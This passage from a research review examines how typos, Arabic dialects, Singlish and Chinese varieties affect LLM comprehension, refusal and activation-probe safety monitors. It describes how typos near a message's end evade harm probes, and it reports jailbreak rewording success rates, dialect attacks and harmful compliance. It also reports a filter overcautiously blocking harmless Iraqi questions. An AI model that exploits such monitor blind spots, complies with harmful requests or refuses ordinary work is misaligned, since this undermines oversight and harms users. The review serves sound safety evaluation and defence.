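The researchers then looked for the 0.5% of neurons (single units in the network) that responded most specifically to typos. To exclude neurons that merely react to fragments of words, they also compared the misspelled text with correctly spelled text split into the same number of tokens. Switching off the typo neurons in the smallest model cut its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons made no real difference. Switching off the typo neurons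 also cut accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so the model probably repairs misspelled words with the same parts it uses to read ordinary ones, rather than with a separate spelling corrector.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested the extreme case of fragmentation by giving models text split into single characters. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The researchers checked whether the activations at each layer matched the vocabulary entries of the original words. At the best layer, models had rebuilt between 51% and 97% of the original tokens. Removing the rebuilt words from the activations in early layers sharply reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary questions, while removing them only in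 late layers had little effect. So the models seem to reassemble words early and use them for the rest of their processing.

Some models handle typing errors better than others. Scores on four sets of questions fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 2 to 9 for Qwen2.5 7B, but by 31 to 36 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama rebuilt a larger share of the misspelled words than Qwen did, but it rebuilt most of them only in its later layers, apparently too late to help much.

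Every letter in that test was correct, so it covers the fragmentation that a typo causes but not the wrong letter itself. A model may have trouble telling the two apart. *Broken Tokens?* tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could identify which of two words was misspelled and which was correctly spelled but oddly split, and the model did no better than chance.

A wrong letter also has an effect of its own. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simple, typo-free stories with one token per letter, so that typos could not change how the text was split. They examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active. The extra features had little to do with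 the text, so a misspelled word seems to add unrelated meanings as well as weaken the right one.

### The cost on harmless tasks

Accuracy on harmless tasks is the measure of comprehension here. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. Six kinds of keyboard error lowered accuracy by 0.9% to 5.9% of its starting level, with an average of 3.0%. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell steeply. On one set of arithmetic problems, it was 30 to 40 points lower once every word had an error.

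The number of letters changed matters less than whether the original letters remain. With 15.7% of characters altered, replacing letters caused a loss of 23.8 points, while swapping neighbouring letters or doubling letters caused a loss of 2.4. Across all the alterations, including rewritten speech, the share of original tokens that remained predicted the loss well (correlation 0.79). Errors concentrated in a few words also do more harm than errors spread across many, because a reader can still guess a word with one wrong letter but often can't guess one with three.

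Step-by-step reasoning helps a good deal with typos. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 arithmetic problems with its reasoning mode on and off. Typos from hitting neighbouring keys lowered its score by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 points with it. Random wrong letters lowered its score only when reasoning was off. This is weak evidence, from one model on one small test, but it suggests that the many current models that reason before answering recover more than these averages indicate.

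Suresh and colleagues report much larger losses in accuracy from fewer errors. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and put one wrong character in 5% of the words of each question. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. Hu and colleagues found average losses below two points for every kind of keyboard error on the science questions of a harder version of the exam.

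GPT-4o mini lost seven points when 5% of words had typos and only six more when the share rose to 75%. The reason is unclear, since one would expect a larger second drop if each typo did its own damage. Some feature of the test, such as how the model had to answer, may account for the first drop. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that adding one irrelevant word to a question lowered accuracy in most of seven models when they had to answer in a single token, but had mostly non-significant effects when they could answer freely.

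Typing errors lower models' scores more in some languages than in others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated keyboard errors in 12 languages and tested 18 open models on them in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. With typos in 10% of words, the Gemma models' scores did not fall in English but fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. The Qwen models' scores fell by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Larger Gemma models lost less than smaller ones (3.7% against 9.9%), but Qwen's largest model was no more robust than its smallest.

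In most of this evidence, the loss is a few percent when about one in ten English words contains an error. Understanding (I) and the ability to answer (q) therefore barely change in the formula A = I × (1 − r) × q, so any large effect of light typing errors on harmful compliance has to come from a change in refusal (r).

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

When a model understands a misspelled harmful request and helps with it, its activations may show whether it missed the harm or recognised it and didn't refuse, which can't be determined from the reply alone.

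Early work on activations treated recognising harm and refusing as one thing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. When the researchers removed this direction from the activations of models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, the models began to answer them. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. A single direction therefore seemed to control refusal, but it was unclear whether it represented recognising harm or deciding to refuse, because the two nearly always occur together in a well-trained model.

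Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because the software adds a few markers after the user's text to show that the user's turn is over.

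At the last token of the instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it accepted resembled those of harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the prompt, they resembled those of harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that the model classifies a request as harmful or harmless at the end of the instruction, then selects between refusing and helping over the next few tokens.

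Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out that the later position might also hold a judgement of harm, but a mistaken one, which would explain the wrong decisions in the second result equally well. They therefore tested the model with a question for which refusing and recognising harm call for opposite answers. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse when there is no such question. If the refusal direction represented harm, pushing along it should also have changed the answer to "Certainly".

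The gap between the harm signal and the refusal signal matters for safety. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that for some jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusal, the refusal signal was weak but the harm signal was still strong. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also left the harm signal mostly intact. The researchers built a detector from the harm signal and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a separate classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe). On jailbreak prompts that used persuasion and had worked on Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time.

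Later work has made refusal look more complicated and has not revived the idea that a single direction controls it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability and for unclear requests. Pushing along any of them had much the same effect, apparently because they share a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between the harm and refusal signals as a weakness and trains a model so that the two rise together.

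The evidence for separate signals comes from plain requests and known jailbreak prompts in models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. It shows that a model can recognise harm and still not refuse, but leaves open whether typing errors cause that failure. The most detailed study of typos inside a model examined a slightly different question.

### One typo, ten tokens

*Latent Undertow* is about probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. Companies can run a probe while the model processes a message and raise an alarm before the model replies. The simplest kind multiplies each number in one activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises the alarm if the total passes a threshold. Designers usually place it at the end of the user's message, where the model has processed the whole message.

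The researchers put single typos into 100 ordinary prompts and measured how much the activations changed in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each typo replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key and kept the number of tokens the same. An activation is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The typos hardly changed the arrow's length, but at the position of the typo they turned it by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer.

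About ten tokens later, the disturbance had faded to below 15% of its original size, probably because each later activation draws on the whole message so far, and one odd word is a small part of that. In Llama, a wrong keystroke ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final activation by 4.7 degrees, compared with 34.6 degrees between the final activations of two unrelated prompts. A change at the very end has no later tokens over which to fade. Replacing the closing question mark with a full stop rotated the final activation by 7.9 degrees, and replacing the question mark with a slash rotated the activation by 26.4 degrees.

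A little geometry explains why this matters to a probe. If an arrow of length R turns by an angle θ, its tip moves by

‖x′ − x‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

where x and x′ are the activations before and after the typo. The probe's total can change by at most this distance times the length of its list of weights. For a turn of 50 degrees the distance is 0.85R, and for 5 degrees it is 0.09R. A probe that reads ten tokens after the typo therefore faces about a tenth of the possible disturbance. The formula gives only an upper limit, since a turn in a direction that the probe ignores changes nothing.

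Next, the researchers trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate harmless messages from malicious ones, using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. The malicious ones included harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, scams and hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones when the text was clean. With an average of 3.3 small errors added per message, such as a wrong key, a stray capital or a missing full stop, it caught 85.4% and missed more than five times as many. At a looser threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages, the errors lowered the detection rate by only 2.8 percentage points.

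Each error was ordinary, but most were near the end of the message, where this probe reads. The test therefore measures an unlucky case, and the average misspelled message would probably do less damage.

### The monitor fails more than the model

A probe might miss a misspelled request because the model no longer recognises the harm. *Latent Undertow* provides a way to check this. It collected the three models' replies to 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts, first clean, then with the few errors just described, and then with a wrong key in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the replies to the altered prompts with the replies to the clean ones, judging 594 pairs in total.

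By its judgement, the models interpreted both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of pairs, and the replies were equivalent in 76.6%. With a few errors, 82% to 96% of replies were equivalent, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With an error in every second word, the range was 50% to 76%. Llama's lowest score was on harmless prompts, so many of these differences have nothing to do with safety. The figure for intent is less reliable on harmful prompts, because a short refusal reveals little about how the model interpreted the request.

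According to an appendix, refusal changed in 27 of 294 pairs of harmful prompts (9.2%), with 12 going from helping to refusing and 15 from refusing to helping. The net shift toward helping was three pairs, which could easily be chance.

The appendix also gives each model's rate under heavy errors, which was 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. These rates must include changes in both directions, although the wording suggests only changes toward helping, because they amount to about 22 prompts and the whole study had only 15 changes toward helping. That would leave only about five of the 27 changes for light errors, out of 147 pairs, and some of those may not be due to typos. Hu and colleagues gave models the same clean question twice and found that 7.5% of answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, because of tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the arithmetic.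 Refusals may be steadier than answers to exam questions, but a count of changed refusals still needs a control in which models get the same clean prompt twice.

*Latent Undertow* claims that heavy typing errors alone get past both the probe and the model's safety training. The evidence is good for the probe, but for the model it consists of these counts, which show unstable decisions more than a loss of safety, and one worked example, in which Llama declined to help and then gave some general information. A misspelling may hide a word that would have triggered a refusal, but it may also make a message look suspicious.

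The light errors show most clearly that a probe's failure on an unfamiliar form of text is poor evidence that the model has stopped recognising harm. They lowered the probe's detection by 12 points, but the models read the prompts correctly and seldom changed their decisions. The probe's results are also harder to interpret because it reads activations after the end of the user's text. If Zhao, Huang and colleagues are right, activations there reflect the decision to refuse more than the judgement of harm.

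### Reading a few tokens later

If the problem is the position the probe reads, changing that position should help more than using a more complex classifier. *Latent Undertow* tested both changes. A small neural network reading the same position lost 12.5 points, no better than the simple probe. Probes that combined activations from many positions did far better on errors near the end, as the table shows. All figures are percentage points of detection lost, with false alarms held at 1%.

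| What the probe reads | A few errors near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Final position only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, equal weights | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, strongest signals | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Probes that average equally over the whole message work well when a few tokens are damaged but badly when half of them are. Probes that can give some tokens more weight than others work better in both cases.

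The researchers also found a way to fix the simple probe. They add a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and place the probe at the end of that text, where the effect of a late typo has mostly faded. The system then discards the added text, so it doesn't affect the model's reply. With the probe retrained at the new position, detection was 99.3% on clean text and 98.7% on misspelled text. The added delay for a single request was under four milliseconds.

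Training the original probe on misspelled examples was less effective. The resulting probe caught 97.5% of malicious messages on clean text and 93.8% on misspelled text. Although the training examples contained random combinations of errors, the probe still did worse on the combination used in the test. Using the neutral text doesn't require guessing which errors will occur.

These results hold for messages from the datasets the probe trained on, but they look much weaker on other datasets. The researchers also trained probes with one dataset left out and tested them on that dataset. Testing on an unfamiliar dataset lowered detection far more than typos did. On the seven datasets that contained both harmless and malicious messages, the original probe caught 38.9% of the malicious messages without typos, and the repaired probe caught 47.2%. Typos lowered detection by another 3.5 points for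 the original probe and 4.5 points for the repaired one, so here the repair improved detection in general but did not reduce the effect of typos.

### How often small rewordings change a refusal

Rewording a request can also change whether a model refuses it, even when every word is spelled correctly. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 requests for malicious software or related text that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, and reworded each one 25 times. GPT-4o gave at least partial help in 4.4% of 1,625 runs, and GPT-4.1 in 5.3% of 1,649. But at least one rewording got past the refusal for 27.7% of the requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1.

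A test with one wording per request would have missed most of these failures. Most requests never succeeded, while a minority succeeded repeatedly. If every rewording had the same independent 4.4% chance of success, about 67% of the requests would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries (1 − 0.956²⁵), but the real share was less than half of that. The content of the request mattered more than the type of rewording. Requests for the text of ransom notes succeeded in 16% of runs with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while requests for working malware code never succeeded.

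These rates are not comparable with the 9.2% in *Latent Undertow*. Heverin started only with requests the models had refused, so any change had to be toward helping. The rewordings also went well beyond typing errors. Some gave the model a role or asked for a more general answer, and answering a milder request is not necessarily a mistake.

Both models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) made small changes to images and text and found that the refusal rates of the GPT-5 and Gemini families moved by less than 0.05 on average. For most of the models it tested, small changes raised refusal rates, and translation had a larger effect than changes to the image. But the average can stay steady even when many individual decisions change. The 12 and 15 changes in *Latent Undertow* would move the overall refusal rate by only one percentage point.

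Small models can still be quite sensitive to wording in 2026. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reworded a sentence that presented the user as a lawyer, without changing the request. A Llama model refused 11 of 200 requests with one wording and 12 with the other, while refusals by Apertus, a Swiss model, rose from 34 to 57.

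## Dialects and regional varieties

Dialect tests near-distribution inputs more cleanly than typing errors do, because nothing in a dialect sentence is a mistake. Someone who writes in Egyptian Arabic or Singapore English shares much of their vocabulary with the standard language and follows a grammar that millions of readers know. Pretraining data includes such writing, though sometimes not much of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a count that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. Even 0.007% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would be about 400 million tokens, if those documents were of average length. Safety training examples, however, are mostly in the standard form. If refusal depended only on the meaning of a request, a harmful request in dialect should get the same reply as its standard version.

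Most of the evidence comes from Arabic. Newspapers and governments use Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak and text in regional varieties that differ from it in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Some regional words can be mistaken for standard words with different meanings. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, gives the example of *hwaya*, which means "many" in Iraqi Arabic but looks like the standard word for "hobby". Iraqi Arabic also has no standard spelling.

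Leading models seem to cope well with Iraqi Arabic. Alseelawi and Aljumaily report that most models score 14 to 18 points lower on Iraqi material than on standard Arabic, but the Iraqi average includes a hard test of extracting details from official letters, and the standard Arabic average includes no equivalent. Without that test, the published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work out at nearly 100% on 100 multiple-choice questions about Iraqi language and general knowledge. For a model like this, an everyday Iraqi question is a near-distribution input.

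### The same requests in six forms of Arabic

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, ran a large paired test using 8,270 harmful prompts, mostly from existing safety datasets. They put all the prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and had people confirm that they were harmful. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, then translated each one into Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian Arabic. This made 49,620 prompts, including the Modern Standard Arabic versions. Refusals to translate would have left out the worst requests, so another model checked for them. It found 157, and retrying resolved all but two.

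The main test covered three models built mainly for Arabic: ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1, with 7, 27 and 41 billion parameters. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, labelled each reply safe, controversial or unsafe, and the researchers counted both controversial and unsafe replies as failures. Their main measure is the *Dialect Shift*:

DS = M(dialect) − M(standard)

M is the average failure rate across 11 categories of harm, weighted equally. A positive shift means the model fails more often in the dialect.

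| Model | Standard Arabic | Average of five varieties | Mean shift in points (95% interval) | Range across varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) | −1.6 to +0.9 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) | +1.1 to +2.2 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% | +3.9 (+2.7 to +5.1) | +2.6 to +5.1 |

Karnak and Fanar failed more often in dialect than in standard Arabic on average, while ALLaM showed no clear change. The model mattered far more than the dialect, since Karnak failed about three times as often as ALLaM in standard Arabic. The change in failure rate between standard Arabic and dialect was also greater for larger models. This could be because larger models process dialect better and so give more usable answers to requests they fail to refuse, but the three models come from different developers and differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

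The averages also hide shifts in opposite directions. For requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, ALLaM's failure rate fell from 19.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 11.4% in dialect, while Karnak's rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3%. Without this category, ALLaM's mean shift is about zero. ALLaM may have refused more of these requests in dialect, understood fewer of them, or answered them less usefully. Abdelnasser and colleagues did not measure comprehension, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

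Individual results changed more than the totals. When the test's 1,004 requests for sexual content were in Lebanese Arabic instead of standard Arabic, Karnak's replies went from safe to flagged for 90 requests and from flagged to safe for another 90, so the total flagged stayed the same. Dialect may not explain all of these changes, because rewording the requests within standard Arabic might have caused many of them too, and the study did not test this.

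### A general model with few failures

The researchers ran the full set of prompts on Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model, to see whether the problem was specific to models built for Arabic. It failed on 1.4% of all prompts in standard Arabic and on 2.5% to 3.6% in the five dialects. With each category weighted equally, the failure rate was 1.3% in standard Arabic and 3.4% to 5.9% in the dialects.

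The second increase is larger mainly because of intellectual property requests, such as requests for the full text of a copyrighted book. Failures on these rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. These requests make up only 166 of the 8,270 prompts, but they count for one eleventh of the category average, and the published figures imply that they account for more than half of Qwen's average shift. Failures on privacy requests stayed at or below 0.5%. So Qwen became much more willing to help with one fairly mild kind of harm, and the evidence for a general loss of safety is weaker.

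Models did not consistently show the largest safety shifts in the variety furthest from standard Arabic. Moroccan Arabic has the vocabulary that differs most from the standard, and Qwen failed most often in it. Moroccan was also the only variety in which ALLaM's estimated shift was positive. But Karnak's largest shift was in Lebanese, and Fanar's smallest was in Moroccan.

### Translation and scoring errors

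The dialect prompts are machine translations, and a translation can make a request vaguer or more blunt. In a native-speaker audit, 120 Egyptian prompts scored 4.98 out of 5 for keeping the harmful intent and 4.59 for sounding like real Egyptian rather than standard Arabic with a few words changed. These scores are reassuring for Egyptian, but the audit did not cover the other four varieties, including Lebanese, where Karnak's shift was largest. The published intervals account only for the choice of prompts, not for errors in translation or scoring.

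Qwen3Guard, which scored the replies, agreed with human annotators on 84.7% of 1,440 replies from the three Arabic models. It caught 89.0% of the unsafe replies, but these figures imply that a little over one in five replies it flagged was safe. More than half of each Arabic model's failures were only "controversial", meaning that their harmfulness depended on context. The failure rates therefore probably overstate how often the models gave the harmful help requested.

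The same errors do less damage to the comparison between dialects. If the guard model makes mistakes at the same rate in every variety, the measured shift will be smaller than the real one, but the mistakes can't create a shift where there is none. The guard model also had little dialect to misread, because 98.5% of the replies that people checked were in standard Arabic, whatever form the prompt took.

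Two other guard models gave conflicting results for Qwen. Its measured failure rate rose from 0.3% in standard Arabic to 3.0% in Moroccan Arabic with Llama Guard 4, but fell from 1.0% to 0.5% with PolyGuard. Both results are weak evidence, because Llama Guard 4 caught only 23.4% of the unsafe replies in the human-labelled set and PolyGuard caught only 6.7%.

### Prompts that native speakers wrote

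Native speakers can avoid the translation problem by writing the prompts themselves. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues recruited annotators who wrote 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects: Algerian, Egyptian, Moroccan, Palestinian and Syrian. They sent 500 of these prompts to seven models and used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the replies were safe. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o mini.

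The paper presents these as results for harmful dialect prompts, but about half of the 500 prompts were probably in standard Arabic. The researchers sampled them, in proportion to dialect and type of harm, from a test set that is nearly half standard Arabic. The paper gives no separate rate for standard Arabic, so the results can't show whether dialect raised or lowered the rate of unsafe replies. Even if all 23 of GPT-4o mini's unsafe replies were to dialect prompts, its rate on those prompts would be about 9%.

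That limit depends on the judge, GPT-5.2, being right, and a person who relabelled 242 replies agreed with it on only 77.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge tended to miss unsafe replies, so the real unsafe rates are probably higher. Because disagreement on more than a fifth of replies is large compared with unsafe rates of a few percent, the order of the safer models is not reliable.

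Both Arabic studies appear to have tested Fanar 2. It gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of the prompts from Zaghouani and colleagues, but it failed on 9.2% of all the prompts in SalamahBench, or 4.2% if controversial replies don't count as failures. The choice of prompts and scoring rules therefore changed its apparent safety more than dialect did.

Dialect may be a bigger problem for guard models that check the user's message than for those that check the reply. Zaghouani and colleagues trained a small Arabic classifier to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.96 for standard Arabic but 0.85 for Moroccan. They suggest that Arabic training text contains too little from the Maghreb, which includes Morocco and Algeria. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same classifier scored 0.95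 on Algerian with fewer than half as many examples.

### Plain translation into Chinese varieties

Harmful requests in unusual forms of Chinese reportedly get past refusal nearly every time, which seems to contradict the small shifts in Arabic. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) tested whether the dialect itself was responsible. The study tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner on 50 harmful requests, using Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, an old written form that nobody speaks today. A GPT-4o judge counted a response as harmful compliance if it largely carried out the request.

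Plain translation had almost no effect. The rate of harmful compliance was 0% to 2% in English, 2% to 6% in Mandarin, and 0% to 8% in the three other forms. The 8% was for classical Chinese on DeepSeek-Reasoner, with four harmful replies out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. The study ran the English and Mandarin tests once alongside each of the three forms. There were five harmful replies in 300 attempts in English, eight in 300 in Mandarin, and nine in 300 in the other three forms combined.

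When Xu optimized the prompts to get past refusal, success rose to between 98% and 100%. It was just as high when the optimized prompts were in Mandarin, so the high rates did not depend on dialect, and translating prompts into dialect without optimizing them did not produce such rates. A success rate near 100% for a "dialect attack" is therefore poor evidence about what happens when someone simply writes in Cantonese. However, Xu used so few prompts that the test could easily miss an increase of two or three points like the ones in SalamahBench.

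### Fewer refusals of harmless prompts in English dialects

Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak" in English, in which dialect phrasing makes a model refuse less. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as one about criticism of anarchism, and asked two open models to respond in one sentence. They wrote the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. In other versions, they included a user profile in standard English that identified the user as Black, White or Singaporean. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so the table shows only the results for Gemma-3-12B, from 2,201 prompts in each form.

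| Form of the instruction | All refusals as counted | Explicit policy refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no profile | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAVE, no profile | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish, no profile | 0.8% | 2 |
| Standard English, "Black" | 28.9% | 7 |
| Standard English, "White" | 20.7% | 15 |
| Standard English, "Singaporean" | 18.8% | 6 |

The large drop is between the prompts that state an identity and those that don't. Compared with plain standard English, AAVE slightly raised the count and only Singlish lowered it. The researchers wrote just one instruction for each dialect, with a language model's help, and checked it against descriptions of the dialect. The Singlish result may therefore depend on the wording of one sentence. The sentence openings were always in standard English.

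Nearly all of these "refusals" were requests for clarification, which are closer to deflection than to refusal. Gemma, for example, asked for the rest of a sentence it was supposed to complete. Of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals across all six forms, only 38 explicitly declined on policy grounds. The requests were harmless, so in signal detection terms the study measures only F, the refusal rate for harmless requests. Fewer refusals here mean that the model did the task more often, and at most that it over-refused less.

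Haq and Saldías also consider it a drawback that replies to dialect instructions were more negative about the people or groups they described. On a scale from 0 to 1, negativity was 0.016 higher for Singlish and 0.006 higher for AAVE than for the plain standard English instruction. These differences are small, and the sentence openings covered subjects such as politicians with criminal convictions, where a more negative reply can be more accurate. The study did not include malicious requests, as they acknowledge, so it can't show that dialect gets models to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

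### Singlish and hateful replies

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a Singapore study by Hu, Hee and colleagues, measured harm more directly. The researchers gave six models a hateful statement from one speaker and asked them to write the other speaker's reply. A good reply would object or decline to join in. They then repeated the test with two examples of hateful replies added to the prompt. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, judged the results.

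| Model | English | Singlish | English, with examples | Singlish, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.00% | 0.52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35% | 0.69% | 3.74% | 3.85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22% | 0.43% | 0.74% | 2.20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00% | 2.42% | 0.12% | 5.14% |
| SEA-LION v2 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 8.78% | 26.36% |
| SeaLLM v3 7B | 2.89% | 8.82% | 2.26% | 16.55% |

Without the examples, hateful replies were more common in Singlish for five of the six models, but the difference was below half a point for three of them. With the examples, all six did worse in Singlish, and the gaps for SEA-LION and SeaLLM were 18 and 14 points. A regional variety that has little effect in an ordinary exchange can apparently have a large effect when something else in the prompt already pushes the model toward harmful replies.

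The results for SEA-LION and SeaLLM, the two models tuned for Southeast Asian languages, show that tuning for a region's languages doesn't guarantee safety in its local English. However, the comparison is less controlled than SalamahBench's. The study used 2,563 statements in English and 2,314 in Singlish, so not every statement had a counterpart, and part of the gap may come from differences in the statements' content. All six models date from 2024, and five of them are small.

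### Harmless Iraqi questions blocked as cyber content

Dialect can also make a safety system too strict. When Alseelawi and Aljumaily tested 27 models on Iraqi Arabic, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned nothing for the same seven questions in three separate runs. Anthropic's system labelled each one a refusal in the category "cyber". The questions were about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, including those for "now", "good" and "children".

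Fable 5 answered nearly all the other Iraqi multiple-choice questions correctly, so poor comprehension is unlikely to explain its refusals. The refusals contained no text, which suggests that a separate classifier blocked the questions before the model could answer. The other 26 models, including two from the same Claude family that lack Fable 5's additional safety measures, refused none of the questions. Alseelawi and Aljumaily conclude that a filter not trained on a dialect can flag that dialect's ordinary words as suspicious. Maddula's finding that Gemma models refused more when a request contained emoji or invisible characters is consistent with this conclusion.

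The evidence that dialect caused the blocking is good but not conclusive. Fable 5 refused none of the standard Arabic questions, but there were only 40, compared with 100 Iraqi multiple-choice questions. A filter that blocked 7% of questions at random would let all 40 through about once in 18 tries. Seven blocked questions on one version of one model are also too few to estimate how often this happens in practice. Still, a test made up only of harmful requests would miss this kind of failure.

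### The size of the effect in ordinary use

When users aren't deliberately trying to get past refusal, writing a harmful request in dialect usually changes the failure rate by a few percentage points at most, more often upward than downward. Across the four models in SalamahBench, the shift ranged from −1.6 to +5.1 points with categories weighted equally. In Chinese, plain translation into the three other forms produced one more harmful reply than Mandarin in 300 attempts. The largest overall increases without added pressure were about six points, for SeaLLM in Singlish and DeepSeek-Reasoner in classical Chinese. The DeepSeek-Reasoner increase came from only three extra harmful replies out of 50.

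An increase of a few percentage points can be large in relative terms for a model that rarely fails. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, Qwen 3.8's replies failed the guard model's check about 14 times in standard Arabic and 25 to 36 times in dialect, roughly double. This fits the earlier point that carefully trained models have the most room for harmful compliance to grow. But Qwen and ALLaM failed least often of the four models in standard Arabic, and only Qwen clearly got worse in dialect, so a single figure for "the dialect effect" would be misleading.

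SalamahBench compares standard Arabic with dialect but has no English version of its prompts. Its researchers argue that Arabic models inherit much of their safety training from English, so some protection may already be missing in standard Arabic, but the study cannot test this without English prompts. None of these studies compared refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same dialect, so it is unclear whether Karnak and Qwen became worse at recognising harm in dialect or less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

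## Mixed languages and changed scripts

Unlike most dialect speakers, many bilingual people switch between languages and alphabets. *Code-switching*, also called code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages within one utterance. *Romanization* is writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script. The two often occur together, for example when Hindi speakers type a mixture of Hindi and English entirely in Latin letters. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) describes such mixing as the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging apps.

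These mixtures follow grammatical rules. The matrix language normally supplies the word order and endings, and the embedded language supplies some of the words. Speakers tend to switch where the sentence structures of both languages match, and they avoid switching between a root and its ending. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant in Nigeria who asked an image generator for "some group of dabbobi in their ranch", where "dabbobi" means animals. A model that reads English well can follow nearly all of that request, so it is a near-distribution input for most models.

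### Tokens, spelling and key words

Romanization changes how a tokenizer splits text. According to *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bangla, Llama 3.1 8B uses 1.25 tokens per character in Bangla script but only 0.40 in Latin letters. For a small Gemma 4 model, the figure drops only slightly, from 0.40 in Bangla script to 0.36 in Latin letters. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey, lists this reduction as one reason developers sometimes romanize text on purpose, since shorter inputs take less computation.

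But models don't always understand text better when it takes fewer tokens. Models in the Bangla study did worse on romanized text, and converting it back to Bangla script by fixed rules recovered almost none of the loss. The restored text had errors in 14% to 21% of its characters, because several Bangla spellings can share one Latin spelling and the rules can't determine which one the writer meant.

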